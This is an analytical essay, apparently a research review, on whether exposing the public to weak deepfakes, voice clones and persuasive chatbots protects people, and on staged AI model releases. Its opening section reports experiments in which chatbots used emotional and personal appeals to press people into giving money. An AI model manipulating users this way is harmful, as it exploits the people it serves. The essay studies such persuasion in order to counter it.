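*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, a game called LLMimic. It resembles *Bad News*, but the player takes the role of an LLM instead of a fake news creator. In about 15 minutes, players go through three stages of an LLM's training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers to questions, and choose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. Along the way, they see examples of manipulation, produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how LLMs use emotion and personal details to persuade.

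The researchers had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One collected donations for the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and gave priority to some as "featured". Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money.

Players had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot. Among those who had watched the video, 32.4% gave money to the chatbot without a cause, and 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%, or about a third fewer people. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the effect could be negligible or large. Fan and colleagues tested the effect only in the same session.

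The lesson carried over to new topics, since losing weight has little to do with hotels or charities. But players were also less likely to give to the charity. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment, because among people who gave money, players gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot without a cause than the others did. Each combination of lesson and chatbot had fewer than 50 people on average, and only some of them paid, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

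It is also unclear how the game builds resistance. Players rated their own understanding of AI more highly in a questionnaire, but these ratings didn't predict whether they resisted, and trust in AI fell about as much among people who watched the video as among players. People who reported more experience with AI were about as likely to give in as people who reported less, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

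A general resistance to chatbots would also have drawbacks. Orchinik and Rand point out that conversations with LLMs have also led people to give up conspiracy theories, and they haven't yet tested their warning in such cases. If it makes people resist whatever a chatbot argues, it will also make them less likely to give up a conspiracy theory when a chatbot correctly argues against it.

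## What harm can early exposure do to public judgement?

Early exposure is worthwhile only if it protects people more than it harms them. People who keep seeing fakes, or hearing about them, may start to doubt genuine recordings, and liars can exploit that doubt. Crude fakes may also convince people that all fakes are easy to spot. Besides the ways they can affect judgement, weak fakes do other damage and give swindlers practice.

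### Doubting genuine videos

In 2018 BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Partway through, the video revealed that the comedian Jordan Peele was speaking the words. Vaccari and Chadwick used it in a 2020 experiment with 2,005 people in Britain. Some watched the whole video, and others watched a cut of 4 or 26 seconds without the reveal. The researchers asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

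Between 15% and 17% of each group said yes, so the reveal made little difference to how many people were deceived. It did affect how many were unsure. About 36% of those who saw a cut version answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the whole video. People who were unsure trusted news on social media 0.175 points less on a four-point scale.

Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may damage trust by spreading uncertainty, but the effect they measured was tiny. Cutting the explanation from the deepfake video raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points. With a loss of 0.175 points of trust per unsure person, average trust would fall by only about 0.015 points. Everyone in the experiment saw a deepfake, so the results compare explained deepfakes with unexplained ones and don't show how seeing a deepfake affects trust relative to seeing none.

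Warnings about deepfakes have had a much clearer effect. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 Americans watched one of the two versions, and about half saw a warning above it that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a scale from −3 to 3, the warning strengthened people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video.

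A second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew he was a Republican. With the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% without it. The share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion was also 14 percentage points lower with the warning, so the warning left some people with a false belief about his record.

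Ternovski and colleagues chose a clip that sounded out of character for a Republican, which gave people a reason to suspect it, and put the warning directly above the video. They don't know how long the doubt lasts. They also tested a warning, and people who have seen many deepfakes might react less strongly to one. Still, the study's result agrees with Hoes and colleagues' finding that well-known interventions against misinformation can make people more sceptical of true news.

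Other experiments found no such rise in suspicion. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) showed 210 people 16 short clips and told them that half were deepfakes. One group first read a text about the dangers of deepfakes. That group judged 10.4 clips authentic on average, against 11.0 in the group with no text, and the difference was not significant. Each group had only about 70 people, but both were clearly too trusting, since they had been told that only 8 clips were authentic.

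Correcting people doesn't seem to make them suspicious of everything. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then had them judge the same 40 again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68%, and from 60% to 68% when the researchers repeated this with a second set of videos. Both times, people caught more of the fakes without rejecting more of the real videos. This is mildly reassuring about distrust but less so about learning, since people still misjudged almost a third of the videos after being told the answers.

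A recent experiment suggests that the public may nevertheless have grown more suspicious. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 Americans in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants had almost no response bias (*c* = 0.02), whereas those in the 2021 experiment had been very reluctant to call a video fake (*c* = 0.52). They were only slightly better at telling real videos from fake ones (*d′* = 0.66, compared with 0.48). We would expect these results if four years of synthetic media had mostly made people more suspicious. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the earlier experiment used altered videos of real people, chosen because they were difficult for detection programs, and most of its participants were British.

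### The liar's dividend

Public doubt can help people with something to hide dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. Politicians tried this before deepfakes were common. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister suggested that photographs of police violence in Catalonia were fake, and an American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes".

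People can also call a real video fake by mistake. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in Pennsylvania in which police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how much a false denial helps a politician. In five experiments, 15,287 Americans read or watched a report of a real politician saying something offensive. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, the politician then either made no reply or falsely claimed that the story was fake. In the false claim, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or blamed opponents and tried to rally supporters.

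The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with making no reply.

| Claim | Text reports, four experiments pooled | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.17 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the report and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. A false claim reduced that to 32–34%. The claims reduced opposition among independents and even among supporters of the other party.

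It is less clear how much of this dividend depends on the existence of fakes. In the remaining experiment, which used only text reports, politicians who called the story fake did better than those who apologised, by 0.10 standard deviations. They did only 0.06 standard deviations better than those who simply denied the story, a difference that was not significant, so mentioning fakes may add little to a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now that everyone has heard of fake news, but they have no older data for comparison.

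False claims of fakery also left trust in the media unchanged compared with when the politician stayed silent. The claims had a mixed effect on belief in the scandal. In the fifth experiment, where the researchers asked most directly, 44% of those who saw no reply believed the politician had really said the words, compared with about 36% of those who read a false claim.

The video results suggest that people still trusted what they could see and hear, at least in 2021 and 2022. Convincing video generators have become widely available since then. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and one of the claims began to work against video. If familiarity with deepfakes caused that change, exposure did direct harm. But the second experiment also recruited participants from a different survey platform and took place just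 after the 2022 elections, when people may have been more willing to support their own side.

Political deepfakes make such denials more believable. In the 2026 midterm campaign, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a deepfake video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. According to The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), the only disclosure was the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. Voters who know that a party did this have more reason to believe a candidate who falsely claims that a real recording is fake.

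### False confidence

Seeing clumsy deepfakes early could make people overconfident that they can spot any fake, because they don't notice the good ones they miss. People who think they can always spot a wig make the same mistake, having noticed only the bad ones.

Plenty of evidence shows that people overrate themselves, but the size of the error depends on how researchers ask. In the 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants' confidence in each answer averaged about 78%, but only 57.6% of their answers were right. The confidence scale started at 50%, which would have pushed the average up. At the end, participants estimated how many clips they had judged correctly, with a small payment for a good estimate. They still guessed too high, but by a rough calculation the error averaged only about 0.2 standard deviations.

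Xue and colleagues found no overestimate on average. Their participants expected to get 61.9% of the clips right and got 62.5%. But they overrated themselves relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. The least accurate quarter expected to score 59% and scored 45%. Some of that gap is inevitable, because people who were unlucky in a test of 18 clips tend to end up in the bottom quarter. People who used generative AI more were better at spotting it, but they also overrated themselves more. This could be because exposure causes false confidence, or because confident people use more AI.

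Some tests instead lowered people's confidence. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023), people rated their ability to recognise AI-written text before and after judging a set of tweets. Their average confidence fell from 2.79 to 1.70 on a five-point scale, even though they had not yet been told their results. Their confidence in recognising disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that people judging product reviews were overconfident overall but grew steadily less confident as they went on, while their accuracy improved slightly.

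Perhaps convincing fakes make people humbler, while poor ones make them overconfident. Both of those tests used text that was hard to tell from human writing, and both told people to look for AI, which social media feeds seldom do. Other studies don't settle the matter. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose after practice with feedback, but the rise was not significant. Hashmi and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy by 12 to 13 points, but they measured confidence only once, at the end, so the practice may not have caused the gap.

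The claim that crude fakes in particular cause false confidence is untested. A proper test would first show crude fakes to some people and polished ones to others, then measure both groups' confidence and accuracy on the same new fakes, but no such experiment has turned up.

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) came closest in *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, though they studied accuracy, not confidence. Visitors to their website saw pairs of photographs and guessed which one an AI program had edited to remove an object. The site revealed the answer after each guess. Among people who judged at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first to 88% on the tenth. The researchers suggested that restricting models such as GPT-2 might therefore leave society unprepared. This is an early version of the exposure argument, although their visitors learned with feedback.

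The researchers also concluded that people seem to learn best from the most subtle fakes, which would weaken the case for starting the public with crude ones. The evidence for this is thin. People did improve faster on visually simpler images, which the researchers associate with subtler edits. But they also seemed to improve faster when the edit covered a larger area, which suggests the opposite, and an independent rating of each fake's quality made no significant difference to how fast they learned. These comparisons also show only which images people got better at judging, not which images taught them the most.

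### Damage done by weak fakes

A fake doesn't have to be very good to mislead people. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment with two invented stories about Irish politicians. When people only read a story, 6% later falsely remembered the event. The figure was 14% with homemade audio or video deepfakes, and 25% with a better video from a paid service. For the story about Simon Harris, the better video reduced people's willingness to vote for him by 23%, but an audio clip reduced it by 31%. The other story had no effect on attitudes.

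Researchers disagree about whether video fakes do more harm than written ones. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that deepfakes convinced over 40% of a representative sample of Americans that made-up scandals were real, but that text and audio were just as convincing. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos of scandals substantially damaged reputations and that text alone did not. If written lies work as well as deepfakes, weak generators add less harm than people fear, because liars could have spread the same stories in writing.

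Weak fakes may also make later ones more believable. According to NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), people in several countries were more likely to believe a deepfake's claim if they had come across the video before. This fits the illusory truth effect. But the American and Dutch research on deepfakes of politicians found no such effect from repeating the false claims. People who remember a viral video may also differ in other ways from those who don't, which could explain the NTU result.

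Public learning does not help some victims. A sexual deepfake can humiliate the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Köbis and colleagues noted in 2021, when the technology was much worse than it is now, that people were already using it on a large scale to "undress" women in photographs. They also mentioned thefts in which criminals had imitated voices to persuade employees to transfer several hundred thousand dollars.

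Weighing such harm against the benefits of exposure requires knowing how much of the harm the early release caused. Counting all deepfake fraud would overstate it, because without that release some scammers would have used another company's model or no AI at all.

Attackers probably also learn faster than the public. A listener fooled by a cloned voice may never find out, but the caller knows within minutes whether the money is coming. In the phishing tests at UC San Diego Health, the choice of email mattered far more than the training did, so a criminal who sent several versions and counted the clicks would learn in an afternoon which one worked best. The same should be true of scripts for cloned voices, although this is inferred from email rather than from evidence of what swindlers have learned.

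### How much suspicion is right?

A defender of early exposure can reply that some added suspicion is justified. If fakes become more common, people should believe less of what they see and hear, even if they are no better at telling fake from real.

Signal detection theory makes it possible to work out how much less. Let *p* be the share of items that are fake, *M* the cost of trusting a fake and *R* the cost of rejecting something genuine. A person should say "fake" whenever the chance that the item is fake, multiplied by *M*, exceeds the chance that it is real, multiplied by *R*. With the two bell curves used earlier in the theory, the best threshold is

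*c* = (1 ÷ *d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*R* ÷ (*pM*)].

Suppose a man gets calls from people who sound like his relatives and say they urgently need money, but some of the voices are cloned. Trusting a clone costs him £2,000, and rejecting a real relative does £100 worth of harm. His *d′* is 1, so he can hear some difference between real and cloned voices but often misjudges them. These figures are invented.

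| Share of callers who are clones | Best *c* | Clones he rejects | Genuine relatives he rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1% | 1.6 | 14% | 2% |
| 5% | −0.05 | 71% | 33% |
| 20% | −1.6 | 98% | 87% |

If the share of clones rises from 1% to 5%, he should become far more suspicious. Keeping his old threshold would cost about £88,000 per 1,000 calls, compared with £60,000 for the new one. But if he adopts the new threshold while only 1% of callers are clones, it would cost him about £38,000 per 1,000 calls, compared with £19,000 for the best threshold and £20,000 for believing everyone. A scare about deepfakes can therefore do more harm than good if it comes before deepfakes become common.

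People seldom know the share of fakes, and the news may not help them estimate it. When Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites in 2021, they found 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, and 62.5% of them contained words such as "threat" or "danger". The share of fakes also varies with the situation. A stranger demanding gift cards deserves more suspicion than a friend calling to chat, and people who learn to adjust their suspicion to the situation do better than people who become equally suspicious of everything.

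In the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, more suspicion would have helped. Half the clips were fake and both kinds of mistake counted equally, so the best value of the bias measure *c* was 0, well below the actual 0.52. By the researchers' figures, removing the bias would have raised accuracy only from 57.6% to about 59.6%, because even the right amount of suspicion helps little when people can barely tell real clips from fake ones.

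A quick way of checking helps people much more. If the man rings his relative back instead of hanging up for good, a false alarm might cause him £1 worth of trouble instead of £100. He should then ring back whenever more than about one in 2,000 such callers is a clone, even if he can't hear any difference. People who doubt a political video can't check it that quickly, because they can't, for example, ring Mitt Romney and ask what he said in 2002.

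## Does releasing models in stages deliver useful exposure in time?

Early exposure can help only if the public meets weak fakes well before strong ones, which depends on how companies release their models. OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, followed the exposure argument more closely than most later releases. OpenAI published four versions from smallest to largest, with 124 million parameters (the model's weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

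*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, says OpenAI hoped staged release would allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt to language models. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), puts more emphasis on the time that the gaps between versions gave people to research risks and benefits as the models grew.

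### What nine months of GPT-2 taught

Four outside institutions did much of that research. The Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use GPT-2, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect its text. Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found the text.

None of this measured whether the public was becoming harder to fool. Cornell came closest by having about 200 people rate the credibility of each model's writing. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the full model. These scores show how convincing each version of GPT-2 was, not whether readers had learned anything. Cornell could have tested for learning by showing the same articles to similar groups in February and November and checking whether the later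 group believed them less.

The scores also make it doubtful that the early versions were weak enough for the exposure argument to hold. The May version scored only 0.84 points below the full model. In another Cornell survey that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, so unselected text was presumably less convincing, but most of those readers noticed nothing they could have learned from.

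OpenAI gave the small rise in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason for releasing the full model. That reasoning makes sense if the aim is to limit extra harm. If readers had learned something from the earlier model, the small difference would also help them apply it to the full one.

Software detectors trained on text from small versions did worse on text from larger ones, whereas training on the larger models' text made them more accurate and robust. If the same is true of people, which is far from certain, they would do better to start with strong examples. In May, OpenAI published samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, partly to help train people to recognise synthetic text. Anyone who found the collection could read the full model's output six months before its release, though hardly anyone outside the field would have looked for it.

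By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Models larger than GPT-2 were public by November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule so that other developers could learn from one complete staged release. Some, including the AI company Hugging Face, had already begun to imitate it. The policy therefore influenced the industry, although OpenAI could not control when the public encountered stronger generators.

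### Shorter stages with fewer people

Companies now mostly restrict who can use a new model, and the restriction can end within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it had judged too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security weaknesses. Only selected organisations got access. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 uses the same underlying model but passes risky requests to a weaker one.

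OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the US government's request. The government individually approved each of the roughly 20 partners that took part, and the Commerce Department cleared a wide release twelve days later (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. OpenAI added that it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

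| Model | First stage | Wider access | What most of the public could use in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Nine months later | Weaker versions |
| Mythos | April 2026 | Under three months later, as Fable 5 | Nothing new |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | Cleared after 12 days | Nothing new |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Paying users "in the coming days" | Nothing new |

The staged releases in 2026 mainly concerned hacking. Some may have worked well for that purpose, but none gave the public practice at spotting deception.

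Leaks also end some stages earlier than the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's language model Llama leaked a week after researchers could request it. A company can't recall weights that people have already copied by withdrawing the model from its own servers.

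A defender could answer that the successive models are the stages, since the public gets a slightly better one each time. The reference post *Staged release* makes a compatible point, that small advances need little smoothing. The advances do come quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, GPT-5.6 went into preview in late June, and GPT-6 Astra followed ten weeks later. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's previous leading model, Opus 4.6, was two months old when the company announced the Mythos preview. By 3 September, Willison (2026) was quoting test scores for Fable 5.1, the successor to a model less than three months old.

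Leading models come out about two or three months apart. That leaves people little time to forget what they have learned, but it also leaves researchers little time to find out what the new fakes look like and explain them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Voice models change less often, but a change can make a cue useless immediately. ChatGPT's voice mode used to wait until the user had finished speaking before working out a reply. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release*, reports that its July 2026 replacement keeps checking during the conversation whether to interrupt or look something up. Someone who had used the old voice mode for years might well have concluded that machines pause before they answer. Free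 users got a smaller version of the new model the same day paying users got the better one, so the weaker version didn't come first.

Safeguards can also remove the part of exposure that might teach people something. OpenAI required the partners testing Voice Engine to get each speaker's consent and to tell audiences that the voice was AI-generated. Those are good rules, but they meant that audiences in these tests had no unlabelled clones to judge for themselves. In September 2026, two and a half years after the Voice Engine preview, OpenAI began offering developers custom voices and telephone support with its newer voice model, as described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

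### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose that half the public meets the weak fakes, 30% of those people learn why they are fake, 40% of the effect remains when stronger fakes arrive, and half of that transfers. The average gain is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or 3% of what the public would gain if everyone had a full lesson and faced a test on the same kind of fake straight away. The figures are illustrative. They also assume that people always think to use what they know, so the true gain would be smaller. A full lesson on headlines is worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy, and 3% of that is 0.09 points, or one extra correct answer in about 1,100.

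The table changes one figure at a time. The ranges are guesses, although experiments on inoculation videos support the range for how much of the effect remains. Almost none remained without an immediate test, and about 80% remained with one. The top figure for transfer comes from the expert readers who moved on to text from o1-pro.

| Figure | Starting value | Low value and result | High value and result | Result at 100% |
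|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets weak fakes | 50% | 25% gives 1.5% | 90% gives 5.4% | 6% |
| Learns why they are fake | 30% | 5% gives 0.5% | 60% gives 6% | 10% |
| Remains | 40% | 5% gives 0.4% | 80% gives 6% | 7.5% |
| Transfers | 50% | 10% gives 0.6% | 85% gives 5.1% | 6% |

Doubling any of the four figures doubles the result, so the most important is the one with the most room to improve, which here is the share of people who learn why a fake is fake. Showing weak fakes to everybody would raise the gain to 6%, while explaining them to everyone who already meets them would raise it to 10%. Forgetting could reduce the gain the most. The gain ranges from less than 0.01% with all four low values to 37% with all four high values, so the calculation can't rule out a useful effect.

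Repeated exposure would add to the gain. Let *L* be the share of the public that learns from each new generation of fakes, and *k* the fraction of a lesson that survives to the next generation, after both forgetting and imperfect transfer. If the rounds simply add up, the gain settles at

*L* × *k* ÷ (1 − *k*).

With the original figures, *L* is 0.15 and *k* is 0.2, so endless repetition raises the gain only from 3% to 3.75%. With two-month gaps, if 80% of a lesson remains and 90% of that transfers, *k* is 0.72 and the gain rises to 39%. But this assumes that another 15% of the public learns something every two months, from fakes that keep getting harder to notice. If only 3% do, the gain settles at about 8%.

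The factors are also likely to be correlated. Suppose half the public is attentive, and 50% of that half learn from a fake and keep 60% of the lesson. In the inattentive half, 10% learn and keep 20%. The averages are still 30% and 40%, but the overall gain rises from 3% to 4%.

A correlation could just as easily reduce the gain. People probably learn most readily from crude fakes, which may have the least in common with later ones. For example, half the fakes might be crude and half subtle. If 50% of viewers learn something from the crude ones and 20% of it transfers, while 10% learn something from the subtle ones and 80% of it transfers, the gain falls to 1.8%.

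### Are the people most at risk the ones exposed?

In that hypothetical population, the average gain is 7.5% in the attentive half and 0.5% in the other half. A scammer who phones a thousand people concentrates on the few who believe him, and most of them will come from the less attentive half. The overall average may therefore overstate the protection for the people most likely to be deceived.

Gradual release probably gives the earliest exposure to people who already use AI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model was due to go to selected organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. A man of 80 who has never opened ChatGPT may first encounter a new generator when somebody uses it to deceive him. In Kim and Kim's portrait quiz, older people did worse, and people who reported seeing more AI did somewhat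 better. These results don't prove that older people lose more money to cloned voices, but they give no reason to think that exposure is reaching the people who need it.

Research on exposure can also miss less educated and older people. The raters in Cornell's GPT-2 study were better educated than average, and the recent Instagram campaign in Britain targeted users aged 18 to 34.

Vaccination helps protect other people in a way that exposure to synthetic media mostly does not, because vaccinated people are less likely to pass on many infections. If someone recognises a cloned voice and hangs up, the scammer can still call someone else. The person who hung up protects others only if they report the call or warn people about it.

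A company could choose its early audience more carefully. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors find a wider range of problems and don't worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. Such a board could also give early access to fraud charities or groups for older people, who could use the new model's output in lessons. The lessons would reach people whom ordinary releases miss, though through training rather than everyday exposure.

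### Showing fakes without handing out the tool

The benefit of staged release depends on what would happen without it. If a company released its best generator with no warning, the public would meet that generator's fakes at full strength, but people would still have seen plenty of poor fakes from older and cheaper models. One company's weak stage adds only the exposure that other companies' models don't already provide, which was perhaps a lot in 2019 and is probably very little now. Abrupt release also gives outsiders no chance to find failures or prepare beforehand.

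The company could also show people fakes without letting everyone make them. OpenAI demonstrated Voice Engine to policymakers well before it offered custom voices to anyone, and its 2019 collection of GPT-2 samples was a similar demonstration for text. In a demonstration, the company can use the strongest generator available, explain what happened, and tell people what to do when they can't hear a difference. A demonstration is also much less useful to swindlers than a public tool.

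When Zhang and colleagues compared reading about deepfakes with playing a detection game, both helped. A short warning about chatbots' motives cut the chatbots' persuasive effect by about half, without anyone first having to practise on a weaker one. Altman would object that people have to experience the technology for themselves, and he may be right about some of them. If hands-on experience turns out to matter, a museum or a bank could let visitors clone their own voices on a supervised machine that keeps no copies.

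But campaigns have trouble holding people's attention. Only 12% of the Instagram users reached by the British advert watched at least half of it. Suppose a similar advert reached the whole public and everyone who watched that much learned the lesson. With the same figures for forgetting and transfer as before, the average gain would be 0.12 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2.4%, slightly less than the 3% from staged release. An advert that taught people to ring back on a known number might do twice as well, because that advice works against any generator. The two approaches therefore produce about the same average learning, and the stronger reasons to prefer a campaign are that it can be aimed at a chosen audience and doesn't give anyone a generator.

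No experiment has directly compared abrupt release, staged release and demonstrations. Such an experiment would be hard to run because a generator released in one town would be difficult to keep out of others.

### Time for institutions

The case for staging is much stronger if the aim is to give institutions time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that AI companies stage their releases so that society has longer to put protective measures in place. They trace a harm through three stages: the use of an AI system, the first damage, and the wider consequences. Society can avoid the harmful use by making it harder or riskier, defend against the damage when someone tries anyway, or remedy the consequences afterwards.

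The table applies this to two kinds of deception. The election examples are theirs, and those for voice fraud extend the same reasoning.

| | Cloned-voice fraud | Fake election video |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Laws against impersonation, and checks on new bank accounts that make stolen money harder to collect | Laws against election interference, and proof that a human is behind each social media account |
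| Defend | Call-back checks, and no voice passwords | Provenance standards, detection tools and public awareness campaigns |
| Remedy | Frozen transfers and refunds | Open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote |

Public learning appears in only one of these boxes, as an awareness campaign.

In a call-back check, a bank that receives an instruction by phone hangs up and calls the number it already has on file for the customer. The check fails if a criminal has changed that number. It also fails if a scammer posing as a grandson has persuaded the real customer to send the money, because the customer will answer the phone and confirm the payment. The bank would need another safeguard against that kind of fraud, such as delaying unusual transfers and asking the customer who requested the money.

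Provenance standards attach a record of origin and edits to a photograph or recording. They help honest people prove that something is genuine, which also makes it harder for a politician to dismiss a real recording as fake. A missing record proves little as long as most cameras and phones don't create one.

Detection software can also help, but GPT-2's staged release shows that progress can be slow even when researchers have time. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful on a large scale. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and the company concluded that detection would also need human judgement, information about where a text came from, and public education.

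Short stages make most sense in computer security, where the defenders are identifiable and can install a fix once they have one. Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, so a few weeks' head start could matter a great deal to a company with unpatched machines. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gives the same reason for giving businesses that model first. There are fewer fixes for deception that one organisation can make on everyone else's behalf, though ending voice passwords is one.

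Institutions can sometimes act before they see public harm. Bernardi and colleagues point out that US research agencies funded work on protecting infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds security flaws. Tests before release can provide the same kind of early warning, and so can private demonstrations like the ones OpenAI gave to policymakers. A defender of staged release might reply that institutions tend to ignore warnings until somebody gets hurt. That reply has some merit, since society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. A limited release can at least show how people use a model, which no laboratory test fully predicts.

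The long gap after the Voice Engine preview gave banks time to follow OpenAI's advice and stop using voice to verify customers. But OpenAI could delay only its own product. Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to make high-quality synthetic media was already quite widespread, so a bank that waited for OpenAI's release would have been exposed to voice cloning with other tools in the meantime.

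How much a staged release helps an institution depends on how fast the institution can adapt. A bank might rewrite its call-back rules in the two or three months between one leading model and the next. If a legislature takes three years to pass a law on impersonation, at least a dozen leading models will come out in that time at the current pace.
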